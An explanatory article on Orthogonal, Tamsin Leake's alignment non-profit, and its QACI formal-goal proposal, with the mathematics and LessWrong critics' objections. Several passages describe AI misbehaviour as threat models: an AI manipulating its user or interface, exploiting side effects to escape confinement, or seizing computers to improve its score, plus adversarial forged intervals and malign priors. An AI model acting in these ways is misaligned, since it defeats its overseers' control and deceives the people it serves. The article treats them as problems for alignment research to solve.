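# Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's alignment research organization

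## What Orthogonal set out to do, and why

Orthogonal is a small non-profit research organization that works on AI alignment. Tamsin Leake announced it in the spring of 2023 with an unusual plan to write down, entirely in mathematics, a goal that would lead to a good world if a very capable machine pursued it, and then to design a machine to pursue it.

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The Alignment Research Center, another non-profit in the field, says that machine-learning systems can behave as though they have goals, but that people struggle to understand or control what the systems are "trying" to do. Greater intelligence does not remove this difficulty. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out the view that an agent of any intelligence can pursue any kind of goal. If an alien offered a million dollars for every paperclip,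 people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and neither would a machine whose goal was to make paperclips for their own sake. Orthogonal presumably takes its name from this thesis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California whose researchers argued that superintelligent AI would, by default, kill everyone. Leake largely shared that view. MIRI also did much of the early work in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how to give one a goal that stays safe no matter how capable the agent is.

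A formal goal is written entirely in mathematics, with no human words for the AI to interpret. "Find the shortest route through these forty cities" is nearly a formal goal once someone supplies the distances. "Make people happy" is far from one, because the AI would have to decide what counts as a person and what counts as happiness, and the result would depend on those decisions.

### The founding post

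In the founding post, Leake described a non-profit based in Europe that would pursue formal goals as its branch of agent foundations. The method had to keep working for a superintelligence. The foremost agenda "for the moment" was QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, a formal goal that refers to what a person would have answered if asked a different question. Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". If it had the money, Orthogonal would also hire researchers who did not work on QACI directly but might find useful "true names", exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as causality or agency. A formal goal needs these definitions as parts.

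The post sought both recruits and money. Leake, whose own research had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that several promising researchers intended to work full time and several more were considering it. With enough funding, Orthogonal would run a fellowship in which people who had shown an interest in the agenda could work with the team and find out whether they were a good fit. Leake also wanted to hear from people who could help with engineering, management and operations.

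Leake saw Orthogonal as doing the research for which other organizations hoped to "buy time" by restraining their AI systems. Orthogonal hoped to talk regularly with MIRI about research and strategy. It also planned to be careful about what it published, because Leake worried about spreading ideas that would help others build more powerful AI. Such ideas are a kind of "exfohazard", information that does harm once it spreads beyond the people who hold it. The post cited the policy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, as a sensible precedent for internal secrecy, and proposed sharing work with outsiders on unlisted web pages by default.

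In practice this caution applied mostly to one half of the plan, the AI that would pursue the formal goal. Leake later explained the proposal in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, a conversation among characters from the Japanese animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. It closes with a list of open problems, several of which carry the warning "possibly exfohazardous, do not publish". These include how to turn an AI that acts once into one that runs continuously, and how to stop the AI from exploiting its own side effects to escape. The character Ritsuko advises anyone with insights into making a machine truly pursue a formal goal to contact the team privately. The policy makes sense on Leake's premises, since an AI that will pursue any goal it is given would be catastrophic with the wrong one. But it meant that outsiders, who could check the mathematics of the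 goal, had much less information for judging the AI.

### Working backwards from a world that survives

Leake explained the reasons for all this on May 5, 2023, in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name carado. Leake proposes coming up with an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives AI, then asking what somebody would have to do for that story to come true. Leake calls this backchaining. It is meant to save researchers from years of confusion over questions that no successful plan requires them to answer. Leake's examples are "what is the shape of human values?" and "what does GPT4 want?"

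Leake had given this account before founding Orthogonal, in *state of my alignment research and what needs work*, which also mentions plans to create an organization. The post describes recursive self-improvement as the most likely route to extinction: an AI improves its own design, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and the process runs out of control before anyone sees it coming. Leake thought that coordination among AI developers was too hard to rely on, and that AI able to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else was close. The world would therefore survive only if a single organization, working alone, built an aligned AI that became powerful enough to protect it permanently.

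Backchaining is only as good as the scenario it starts from, and readers have to take much of Orthogonal's scenario on trust, because Leake wrote that the detailed case for the self-improvement threat was itself potentially too hazardous to share. Other people who feared extinction from AI had different ideas about how to prevent it. One LessWrong commenter liked backchaining as a strategy but wanted to see the approach tried separately on plausibly easier problems first. The commenter also wanted a plan that degrades gracefully, so that avoiding disaster would not depend on solving the hardest problem or on reaching superintelligence. A reader of the dialogue similarly suggested making the system just capable enough to end the period of acute danger. Such a system might use biotechnology or computer security to head off the threat and leave the deep philosophy for later. carado believed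 instead that the AI has to leave human hands and augment itself "to unfathomable capabilities" to save the world at all. Most of what is distinctive in Orthogonal's program follows from that belief, because a goal that only has to guide a modest system for a few years does not need to hold up against everything a superintelligence might learn.

### Why a new kind of AI

Leake thought the AI that needed aligning was a strong coherent agent (SGCA, in Leake's abbreviation), which pursues one consistent goal effectively, rather than the AI of 2023. In Leake's view, language models were not such agents, and the notion of a goal barely applied to them. But Leake expected that a strong coherent agent could emerge from the same technology without anyone setting out to build one. Whoever was running the computers at that moment would not get to choose its goal. Since almost all possible goals are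 incompatible with human survival, the default outcome would be extinction.

From this carado concludes, "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI," which is the basis for Orthogonal's work. If nobody can choose the goal of an agent that emerges by accident, people have to design an agent whose goal they can choose, and separately design the goal. Current machine learning models could still serve as tools in the design work, and once a design existed, Orthogonal might ask the large AI companies to merge with it and assist. Leake rejected taking a system with no clear goal and trying to fit one to it afterwards.

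The premise about coherence is open to dispute. A familiar argument for it is that a sophisticated system will not let others exploit it, because being exploitable gets in the way of acting competently, and that a system nobody can exploit must be maximizing expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, contends that this argument fails, though more modest and more plausible arguments can replace it. A LessWrong commenter on the theory of change was "not at all convinced" that a strong agent with one coherent goal is a viable form for a generally capable system in the real world. Leake can concede part of this objection, because the danger requires only that someone ends up with such an agent, not that every advanced system becomes one. But Orthogonal's remedy requires that people can deliberately build a strong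 coherent agent from a design that takes a goal as its input, and that they do so before someone builds one by accident.

The obvious worry was that the formal approach would take too long. Before founding Orthogonal, Leake had argued that if aligning existing machine-learning models would take, hypothetically, fifty years, and aligning something different could take as little as five, then researchers should work on something different. A reader replied that people had pursued the formal approach for over twenty years with very little sign of progress, that its main advocate seemed to have given up, and that nothing supported the figure of five. Leake had offered the numbers only as an illustration, but the reader still identified a real gap in the argument, because showing that the popular approach is hopeless gives no reason to think the unpopular one would be quick.

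### Why mathematics, and what "eventually aligned" means

Suppose a medieval physician swears an oath to keep every patient's four humors in balance, and then learns modern physiology. There are no humors. The oath has not become difficult to keep, it has stopped referring to anything, and the physician must now choose among several new oaths that each resemble the old one in some respect. Leake feared that an AI would meet the same trouble with any goal stated in concepts from its own picture of the world. As the AI learns, that picture breaks and re-forms. The goal may also fail to carry over when the AI builds an improved successor. carado calls the first problem an ontology break, an ontology being the set of things that a mind takes to exist. A formal goal is meant to avoid it, because a mathematical expression does not change its value when somebody's physics improves. (Several readers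 doubted that anything worth wanting could take such a form.)

The payoff is a property that Leake calls being *eventually aligned*. Most safety methods hold, if they hold at all, up to some level of ability, past which the system may outgrow them. Leake wanted a goal that is right from a certain level of ability onwards. Let *A* be the set of actions open to an AI and let *U* be a function, fully defined in mathematics, that gives each action a score. The best action is then

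*a\** = argmax *U*(*a*), taken over all *a* in *A*.

Whether *a\** would be good for the world has an objective answer, which does not depend on what kind of machine does the maximizing. More intelligence brings the machine closer to *a\**, so it helps if *a\** would be good and makes matters worse if it would not.

Nothing could compute such a *U* exactly, because its definition refers to the whole history of the universe. Leake therefore splits the problem in two. An imaginary oracle with unlimited computing power defines the right action, and a real AI with limited computing power has to approximate the oracle well enough to act satisfactorily. In the dialogue, Ritsuko defends this by imagining a simple early state of the universe run forward until it contains the room she is in, and asking whether the boy Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle.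 An exact answer would take an absurd amount of computation, but anyone who knows Shinji can guess. Her rule is to solve each half of the problem on the assumption that the other is solved, so objections to the goal don't count as objections to the machine, or vice versa.

A standard algebraic result, not Leake's own, shows how close a real AI can come to the oracle when it has only an estimate of *U*. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε for any action, and the AI picks the action with the highest estimated score, then that action's true score is at most 2ε below the best possible score. In the worst case, the estimate undervalues the best action by ε and overvalues the chosen one by ε. Greater ability helps by shrinking ε, which brings the AI closer to the oracle.

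The same algebra shows where the plan could fail. The bound holds only if the estimate is accurate for every action, including bizarre ones that no person would consider, and a maximizer tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates. *U* must also be defined so that a small shortfall in score means a small shortfall in how the world turns out. Leake knew that the early period was a problem, because an eventually aligned goal guarantees nothing about what the system does before it becomes aligned. Somebody has to make sure that the system is already past that point at launch. A separate danger, listed in *state of my alignment research and what needs work*, is that training produces a machine containing another optimizer, which takes over and pursues a different goal even if *U* is perfect.

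Leake gave the plan low odds. Leake more or less agreed with the objection that no new kind of AI would be ready in time, writing that "we still mostly die." Leake did not expect the plan to save more than half of all worlds, "or maybe even >10%", but claimed it would account for most of the worlds that anything saves. If 4 worlds in 100 survived and formal goals accounted for 3 of them, the plan would fail 97 times out of 100 and still be the best thing to work on. This is why the founding post promised "dignity", Yudkowsky's term for improving humanity's chances even when they remain poor. The claim also depends on a low opinion of the alternatives, which Leake held. Leake thought governance might delay the danger by a few years at most, and that raising awareness of the risk could tempt governments to join the race. Leake also considered most attempts to control what goes on inside current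 models a net harm once published.

### The argument from survival

By 2023 there was an easy objection to all of this, which Shinji raises in the dialogue. The most impressive AIs were language models, and they did not scheme to remake the planet. Perhaps intelligence is simply like that, and the coherent agents of the older literature existed only in theory.

Ritsuko answers that nobody could have observed anything else. On this view, everyone dies shortly after someone publishes a way to make an AI pursue a coherent goal, so anyone still alive sees only harmless AI. Language models are as impressive as AI can get without killing everyone. Many versions of history might even have ended during the "AI winters", the periods when progress in the field stalled, and the survivors would not know. carado likewise writes that strong coherent agents are absent from our world because "in worlds in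 which SGCA was built (and wasn't aligned), we die."

Ritsuko compares the skeptic to someone who plays Russian roulette twenty times, survives, and concludes that the gun is broken. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gun has six chambers and one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before each pull. The chance of surviving twenty pulls with a working gun is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%. An onlooker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the gun was broken should now raise that to about 28%. Ritsuko's advice implies that the player should stay at 1%, because the player was never going to observe a death. Humanity has no onlooker, so it must reason as the player does.

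A commenter on the dialogue thought this sort of reasoning goes wrong in general. When evidence goes against someone's model of the world, they can either revise the model or explain the evidence away. The commenter thought that explaining it away only when extinction is at issue means "going a bit insane" exactly where the stakes are highest. Probability theorists disagree about whether survivors can treat their survival as evidence, and neither Ritsuko nor the commenter settles the question.

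They may not have to, because one can take the gun apart. Another commenter suggested that inventing catastrophic AI may reliably require some large minimum of computing power, experiments and researchers' time, which the world had not yet reached. Anyone who looks at how the best systems work and were developed can explain the past without strange coincidences, and can infer that most nearby histories have probably not destroyed themselves. This is the best of the replies because it relies on evidence that survival does not filter, such as what computers could do in a given decade and what problems the programs of the time ran into. If slow hardware and disappointing programs explain an AI winter, there is no need to suppose that many other worlds were destroyed. The commenter still thought that most histories, including ours, were heading for doom in the near future.

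ChaosGPT was also a counterexample to the claim that coherent agents kill everyone as soon as somebody publishes them. People had set up this language model to run as an agent with the explicit goal of destroying humanity, and all it could do was "mumble to itself about nuclear weapons". The commenter who raised it expected the objection that ChaosGPT did not pursue its goal coherently enough to count, and replied that it was too dumb to do so, which was the point. Capability makes an agent deadly, above all the capability to improve itself. People can therefore encounter weak agents and survive to study them, which Ritsuko does not allow for. But the same commenter thought the threshold for self-improvement was not very high, somewhere around the upper end of competent human engineers and scientists, and the counterexample does not affect Ritsuko's argument about agents above that threshold.

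On LessWrong, a critic of the theory of change objected that the argument from survival makes an unverifiable claim about parallel histories, and that Leake did not need it. Many people, including Conjecture's Connor Leahy and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, expected powerful AI soon on ordinary grounds. Ritsuko partly concedes this. She suggests that anyone who distrusts such reasoning ignore the observed record and ask directly how hard it is to build coherent agents. On that question, she thinks "the usual MIRI arguments hold just fine". She also says that the argument from survival changes nothing about what people should do. Its only role was to discount the evidence from harmless language models. Without it, Leake's case rests on the older arguments about agents, and the behavior of real AI systems counts as evidence for or against them.

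## How the QACI proposal works

In QACI, a computer generates a large random file, the question, and shows it to a person. The person thinks about it for a while and then saves a second file, the answer. Later, somebody switches on an AI whose goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different.

That "would have been" is an everyday counterfactual. Nobody asked Maria yesterday for the capital of France, but anyone who knows her can work out that she would have said Paris. The real question in QACI is noise, so the real answer isn't useful. The useful information is what the person would have written if the question file had held a page of plain English instead. The question-answer interval is the time between the two files. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* explains that the abbreviation is pronounced "quashy".

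Leake expected that a capable AI told to ask a living person would manipulate the person or the interface until it got whichever answer made its job easiest. QACI instead uses an interval that ends before the AI starts, so nothing the AI does can change what the person would have written. The AI's designers also fix the first question in advance, so the AI doesn't choose it.

### Asking a person instead of inferring values

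Leake took the idea of a user fixed in the past from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a scheme by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. In PreDCA the AI considers hypotheses about the whole universe and looks in each for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then identifies which precursor is its human user, infers that user's goals from their behavior, and pursues those goals.

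Leake worried that such a search might settle on something other than the user, such as a nearby fly or the process of evolution. QACI therefore searches for a file. A string of several gigabytes either matches the file or doesn't, whereas searching for an agent requires a mathematical theory of what an agent is and another of what it wants. QACI also gets the user's values from their answers to questions, so it needs no theory for inferring them from behavior. But the user has to give good answers, which is hard with only a day or a week to specify a goal for a superintelligence.

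Leake's solution is to let one interval call another. The person can answer with a request to put a new question, with notes attached, to the same person at the start of the same week. That second version reads the notes, makes some progress and passes on new notes. The chain stops when one version returns a finished piece of mathematics. A chain of 5,200 one-week intervals would amount to a century of thought, but none of it has to take place, since the AI only has to estimate what the chain would finally return. Leake regards this long reflection as a way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

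The calls can also branch. Fifty versions of the person might start from fifty different prompts, and another version might compare their results. If a truck hits the person in one of the imagined weeks, later versions can notice the missing answer and continue from the other answers. An answer may also contain a calculation that no physical computer could finish, and the result goes into the next question. Leake calls this a mathematical oracle.

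Fixing the user in the past seems to freeze that person's values too. Leake accepts this and thinks it does no harm if the person is reasonable, because a reasonable person would want people to be able to reflect and change their minds, not to watch the most popular television show of 2023 forever, and would be glad to have that commitment frozen.

### Finding one file among all possible universes

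Leake worked out the mathematics with Julia Persson, also at Orthogonal, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023). They begin with every universe a computer could run, because a goal without human words in it cannot simply refer to "our universe". A world-state, ω, is a complete snapshot of a universe at one moment. The symbol α stands for an initial world-state together with the rules for computing what comes next. A function takes any world-state and distributes weight over its future states.

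Later states get less weight, in proportion to 1/(*n*+1)² after *n* steps of computation. The thousandth step gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. If the weight halved at every step instead, the thousandth would get less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ of the first step's weight, and a universe as old as ours would get almost none. The universes run on a quantum machine for a similar reason, because an ordinary computer might need exponentially many steps to compute a world with quantum physics. One reader of the dialogue found the squared formula arbitrary. Leake more or less agrees, and has Ritsuko reply that some choice has to be made eventually.

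The definition then has to pick out one computer at one time, using blobs, which are strings of bits so long and random that they are unlikely to appear anywhere else. An earlier post, *QACI the problem of blob location causality*, compares them to coordinates. The formalization uses three blobs that people would actually store. One is the question, *q*, and the other two are "observations", very large bundles of data that help the AI recognize the world it is in. According to Leake and Persson, the observations would probably include an explanation of QACI, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia with other large parts of the internet, and a language model. People would produce the first observation before the question, and the second after the question but before launching the AI.

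Leake illustrates blob location with a simple universe, Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A program *f* splits the whole grid into the blob *b*, which might sit in a particular row of cells, and τ, a record of everything else. A second program *g* builds a grid from τ and any replacement blob *b*′ of the same length. Given the new grid, *f* must return *b*′ and the same τ, for every possible *b*′. A pair of programs that meets this condition has found the blob and can also produce the world that would have existed with different bits in its place.

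A great many pairs will pass, and most of them are useless. The formalization therefore gives each location a weight, which in simplified notation is

weight = simplicity(*f*, *g*) × closeness(ω) × overlap(ω, ω′) ÷ [time(*g*) + time(*f*)],

where ω is the world-state with the real blob and ω′ = *g*(*b*′, τ) is the altered one. The overlap divided by the running time is averaged over all replacements *b*′. Leake explains the multiplication as a logical "and" for degrees of confidence, so a location that does very badly on one factor cannot count for much overall.

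Simplicity favors pairs with short descriptions. Without it, *f* could contain the entire blob and "find" it in an empty universe. The formalization scores the two programs jointly, so information that both need counts only once. Separate searches can also share information through a common string ξ. For example, ξ might describe how to read a certain laptop's memory, so that each search only has to specify a date and a range of addresses. Leake refused to let the searches share the observations this way, because the programs could then return them as constants without looking for them in the world.

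Overlap measures how much history the real and altered worlds have in common. It is needed because *g* could return a world that contains the new question but also has a different person at the desk, which would make the answer worthless. *QACI the problem of blob location causality* points out that if a quantum process generated the question, inserting a different one may just mean finding another branch of history in which the process came out differently. The two branches would share everything up to the moment when the computer made the file.

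### Why the nearest match counts

The same post distinguishes two ways to get the location wrong. A naive mislocation picks out garbage, and Leake hoped that garbage from many places would roughly cancel out. An adversarial mislocation, which is worse, picks out fake questions and answers planted by another agent, perhaps a distant alien civilization or a badly designed AI on Earth. That agent fills its part of the universe with fakes that are as easy as possible to find, to control whichever AI relies on them.

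Giving slower programs less weight offers some protection against simulated copies. Suppose, for illustration, that the question blob exists both on the real computer and on a copy that an adversary simulates. The adversary has laid out the copy's memory so that the programs for finding the blob there get 32 times the simplicity weight of the programs for the real computer. But these programs run 100 times slower because they must first decode the simulation. With everything else equal, the real computer has a weight of 1 and the copy has 32/100, or 0.32, so the real computer gets 1/1.32 of the total, about 76%. If the copy's programs run only 10 times slower, the copy's weight is 3.2, and the real computer's share drops to 1/4.2, about 24%.

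A factor of 32 is small under the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest. Each extra bit in the shortest description cuts the weight to roughly a quarter, so a difference of two or three bits would cancel it out. The number of bits also depends on the programming language that the measure uses. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which preceded the 2023 version, listed this dependence as one way the scheme could fail, since arbitrary details of how one encodes a computer might outweigh everything else.

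The earlier sketch also accepted intervals anywhere in the world, including the far future, where an adversary has the most room to plant fakes. For each pair of programs, Leake and Persson instead keep only the matching world-states that carry the most weight in the distribution over futures. These should be the earliest matches, since weight tends to fall with time. If a person receives a question on Monday and saves an answer on Friday, the rule then keeps that interval and excludes any forged answers that an AI spreads through the galaxy a thousand years later.

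Later forgeries drop out only for pairs of programs that find both the forgery and the real file. If a pair works on the forgery but fails on the real file, the forgery is its earliest match and stays in the calculation. The closeness factor still lowers that match's weight because it comes late, but an adversary can try to offset this with simpler programs. In the toy example, the two computers were equally close, so this factor made no difference. The most serious disputes about QACI concern the problem of malign priors, which is how much weight adversaries could capture in practice.

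### From a signed answer to a single action

Once the question is located, *g* can replace it with a counterfactual question *q*′, and the search for an answer can begin in the futures of that altered world. The length of the blob no longer helps in this search, because nobody knows the answer in advance and every string that the person might have saved has to be considered. A plain search would return whichever string was easiest to find, and a string of zeros is very easy to find on any computer.

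Leake and Persson deal with this by requiring a signature. If π is the text of the answer, the search looks for

Sign(π, *q*′) = ExpensiveHash(π followed by *q*′), followed by π.

A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, about 268 megabytes. Somebody has to compute it from both the question and the answer, so it would hardly ever appear by accident, and a string of zeros no longer passes. The signature is meant to make the answer as distinctive as the random question was, though one reader of the formalization could not see any purpose for cryptographic signing in it.

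The function QACI(*q*′) then gives each possible answer π the total weight of all the places where its signed form appears. Leake keeps the whole distribution, not just the most likely answer, so that there is another to try if that one is unusable.

The first counterfactual question would be something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the original file. Another function evaluates the answer as an expression in a formal mathematical language. For example, "1+2" evaluates to 3, while "hello" has no value and is discarded. To count, the answer must be a program that produces a scoring function when given the question, the observations, the hypothesis α and the location of the question. The person needs these inputs for the long reflection because they let an answer call another interval from the same starting point. If every call had to locate the question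 again, the chance of finding the wrong location would grow with each call.

These steps assume a single hypothesis about which universe is real and where its blobs are. The final function, Score, combines the results across all hypotheses according to their weights. Leake and Persson first rescale the weights of the answers for each question location so that they sum to 1. Otherwise a hypothesis would lose influence whenever the person's answer was hard to find, and an answer produced by long, complicated reflection might be very hard to find.

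In the toy example, the AI's choice can depend on how much weight the real computer gets. Suppose the person at the real computer scores action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2, while the adversary's copy leads to scores of 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B. If the real computer gets 76% of the weight, a simple average gives A about 0.71 and B about 0.39, so the AI should choose A. If it gets only 24%, A gets about 0.29 and B about 0.81, so the AI should choose B, as the adversary wants, even though the person's scores haven't changed.

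The AI receives Score, outputs one action that it expects to score highly, and halts. Leake suggests that the action could be a Linux command, and expected it to build and launch a second, better AI, which could go on acting and learning. The first AI then avoids many of the difficulties of an agent that keeps observing the world and revising its plans, but the second AI still faces them.

Nobody could calculate Score exactly, so the AI has to estimate it. The earlier sketch proposes using something like logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

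### The placeholders

Leake and Persson believed that their formalization had "most critical details filled in". Its structure is complete, in that each function's output is the right kind of input for the next. But for several functions, the formalization only describes what the function should do. Until someone defines those functions, Score is a family of possible goals, and the best action may differ between them.

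The expensive hash is the clearest case. It has to be too hard for the AI to compute by any trick, yet easy enough for people to compute outside the AI. It must also take longer to compute than the correct *f* and *g* could run, so that they have to find signatures in the world rather than manufacture them. Leake and Persson's one suggestion is a hash that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones. That would be a strange restriction to rely on, given that the AI's single action is supposed to lead to something much more powerful. Leake and Persson thought they might later find a more formal definition that checks that neither the AI nor the search programs are computing the hash.

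Leake and Persson give two candidate rules for combining scoring functions, marked with a symbol meaning "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". One is the simple average. The other is Rose bargaining, a method by a researcher who goes by Diffractor, which is meant to stop scoring functions from gaining influence through threats. The choice matters most when adversaries control some of the weight, because under a simple average an adversary can assign terrible scores to every action except the one it wants.

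The physics is also a sketch that Leake did not have strong confidence in, and a gap in it affects the rest of the construction. To measure how far a second world-state lies in the future of a first, the suggested formula multiplies the first's weight at some step by the second's weight at a later step, with both steps counted from the beginning of the universe. This establishes that the second comes later, but not that it grew out of the first. An answer could therefore come from a branch of history in which nobody had asked the question. The signature closes most of this gap, because a file signed with *q*′ should rarely exist where *q*′ was never asked, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who can compute signatures. The overlap factor has the same weakness, since any two late states in one universe would appear to share a past.

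Other pieces, such as the formal language for answers and the encoding of mathematical objects as bits, are closer to ordinary engineering. Leake and Persson also left open whether the observations should be fixed files or data fetched from the internet whenever the AI looks something up. The second option would let the AI draw on far more information about the world, but Leake thought the security risks probably ruled it out.

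The largest placeholder is the AI. Orthogonal had always treated it as a separate design problem, and the formalization specifies only that it takes a scoring function and returns an action. In her dialogue, Leake adds that the AI must care only about the score of its output, and that its designers must confine it so that its output is its only meaningful effect on the world. Without this confinement, the AI would have a reason to take over the world's computers to get a better estimate of Score.

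## The disputes over whether QACI could work

Readers raised most of the objections to QACI in comment threads on LessWrong. Some doubted that a mathematical goal was worth having. Others accepted the aim but doubted that QACI's mathematics, or any AI people could build, would achieve it.

### Can a mathematical goal capture what people value?

One reader of Leake's theory of change, who uses little mathematics to reason about moral philosophy, doubted that an AI could use it to work out how to be good. The reader said their own moral judgment depends on recognizing fuzzy features, which the brain encodes in the activity of many neurons at once, and that no simple formula could replace this. They saw no reason to trust an AI with a formula that would get their own decisions wrong. Another commenter said that no equation tells a rescue robot how to save somebody from a burning house.

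These would be serious objections to a formula that listed moral values, but QACI contains no such list. Its mathematics identifies a file, and through the file a person, and leaves moral judgment, including its fuzzy features, to that person. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a LessWrong post from April 2024, defends the general idea. It argues that a superintelligence will form an excellent model of human values whether or not it is aligned, so its designers don't need to know those values themselves and only need to give it a goal that refers to them. A commenter compared this to a theory in the philosophy of language. Under that theory, somebody who has never heard of atomic numbers can still refer to gold as the yellow metal that people have always prized and that chemists call "gold", just as somebody can refer to "the contents of that box" without knowing what is inside.

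This also explains why Orthogonal chose to point at something as odd as a long random string. A reader suggested practicing on an easier problem, such as designing an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the world. Orthogonal replied that diamond is harder, because a designer would have to define it in a way that still holds after new discoveries in physics, whereas a long random string is only information. If the person in the interval wanted diamonds, QACI would produce them anyway.

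Another commenter asked whether the AI could instead search for the simplest concept that fits an English description of QACI. Leake answered that an informal definition lets a superintelligence choose whichever reading makes its job easiest. Someone else asked what would happen if there were no function that an AI ought to maximize. Leake thought the person in the interval could also handle that by returning a function that favors actions leading to something other than maximization. One such action would be to build a corrigible assistant, an AI that accepts correction, to help people find a better scheme.

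The objection that morality won't fit into a formula therefore doesn't apply to QACI, but the demand for continuous alignment is harder to dismiss. A critic of Orthogonal's theory of change argued that people and AI systems both keep revising their understanding of the world, so a goal that suits them today will stop suiting them later, and somebody has to keep realigning them. The critic thought that even mathematics offers no fixed basis, because people still disagree about its foundations. Those disagreements matter little for QACI, because they mostly concern things like infinite sets, and the rival schools agree about what a program outputs if it halts. On changing values, Leake holds that people don't want to lose the values they care about for their own sake, and that most apparent changes in values are changes in how to achieve them.

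Critics also argued that controlling an AI always requires a feedback loop in which somebody detects and corrects errors. In their view, any advanced AI will gradually drift towards whatever conditions suit its hardware, which tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body does. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leake replied that QACI's first AI has no such loop because it acts only once, and that it could design a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. Leake added that an aligned AI with no rivals would notice the drift and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down.

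This is a good reply if the first AI really is aligned. The critics wanted continuous correction in case it isn't, and QACI offers little protection in that case. *The formal goal is a pointer* acknowledges that if the designers' formal goal points to something they didn't intend, the AI will understand that they failed and "maximize this other thing instead".

### Would it work before superintelligence?

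One reader of Leake's *Evangelion* dialogue wanted a system just capable enough to end the danger. The reader called for a "capabilities dial" and thought QACI's restrictions made this difficult. An AI that can affect the world only through its output, and that has to find whatever scores highly under the mathematics, would probably need to be strongly superintelligent before it could do anything useful. The reader expected that, in the AI's position, they would need to be "a LOT smarter to even begin making progress". They thought a better target was something like a friendly superhero, with slightly superhuman intelligence and very good ethics.

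Orthogonal answered a similar comment on the theory of change by saying that the newer version of QACI scores actions, whereas an earlier one scored whole worlds. A weaker system could therefore, without having to take over anything, output something modest, such as a textbook from the future or readable advice on how to end the period of acute danger. A stronger one, also without a takeover, might explain how to build a corrigible AI.

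The change widens the range of useful outputs, but it doesn't make the scores easier to estimate. Suppose a helpful text has a true score of 0.7 and a persuasive but harmful text has one of 0.2. A weak AI whose estimates can be wrong by 0.3 might rate them at 0.4 and 0.5, and print the harmful one. Turning the dial up would reduce the error, but at the low settings, where the critics hoped for limited but good advice, they might get bad advice. The person in the interval could help by scoring everything at zero except a few safe kinds of output, but the AI would still have to predict that the person would do this.

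A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked about the same period, when the AI must avoid catastrophic mistakes while it is still too limited to fully understand its own values, yet be confident enough in its guesses to do something useful. The commenter noted that Leake had recognized this problem, but could find nothing resembling a solution in Orthogonal's table of contents for QACI. The post's author suggested adapting the "Hippocratic principle", roughly the rule that an AI should not make things worse by its user's own standards. But the principle refers directly to the user's values and beliefs, and the author saw avoiding such references as QACI's big advantage over PreDCA. Adapting the principle was therefore a research problem in itself, and the early period remains one of the weakest parts of the plan.

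### Does the mathematics pick out our world?

More intelligence would not help if the scores depended on the wrong universe. The worry is that QACI's simplicity prior, which favors hypotheses with short descriptions, is malign, meaning that it gives much of its weight to hypotheses containing agents that try to steer whoever uses the prior.

The argument usually starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere is using this method to make an important decision. They could then copy the data that the user has seen to a conspicuous spot in their own universe. "Run this universe and read that spot" would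 then be a hypothesis that fits the user's evidence. Its predictions would stay correct until the beings had something to gain from a false one.

Past evidence can't distinguish this hypothesis from the honest one, so their relative weight depends on length. If the malign program takes 990 bits and the honest one takes 1,000, the malign program gets 1,024 times as much weight. The honest program might well be longer, because it has to specify where in our universe the user is, which may be hard to describe. The beings behind the malign program can choose a place that is easy to describe. But they have to work out whom to imitate, and they may have many targets for the same few easily described places. Nobody has calculated the lengths.

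Leake saw a version of this danger early. An AI or remote aliens could plant fake intervals, so *QACI the problem of blob location causality* suggests finding the first instance of the AI and looking only at intervals before it. Leake therefore leaned towards treating each world as a separate program, since "first" has a clear meaning within one world.

That is a strong defense against the AI itself, and the later rule that favors the earliest match has a similar effect. It does much less against aliens in another universe, where their forgery may be the earliest match. They would probably have to simulate our universe to copy the question's random bits, so the forgery would appear late in their history and lose weight. But QACI's penalty for lateness is mild by design. If a forgery takes a million times as many steps to appear, its weight is divided by about a trillion. Under the simplicity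 measure in the formalization, a description only 20 bits shorter would make up for that.

In *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (2024), Leake proposed a different kind of prior after considering some simpler remedies. Combining hypotheses with a geometric average instead of an ordinary one would redistribute the influence of the malign ones, but probably wouldn't remove it. The AI could also prepare for the worst case across all its hypotheses, as in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty. But for almost any action, some hypothesis will predict disaster, so the AI might do nothing forever. A commenter objected that the worst case in infra-Bayesianism concerns the limits of the hypotheses anyone can write down and has little to do with adversaries. Leake replied that the AI gets stuck either way.

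Leake gives the example of a chatbot that outputs, every second, its prediction of what its user would add to the conversation after a long reflection. With an ordinary prior, predicting the user would mean searching for programs that behave like the user. Some of these would be impostors, whose predictions lead the chatbot to manipulate the real user or exploit a flaw in the hardware. The prior has to keep the impostors from dominating before the evidence has narrowed down the hypotheses. It doesn't have to contain a perfect model of the user, because a hypothesis that defers to the real user is good enough.

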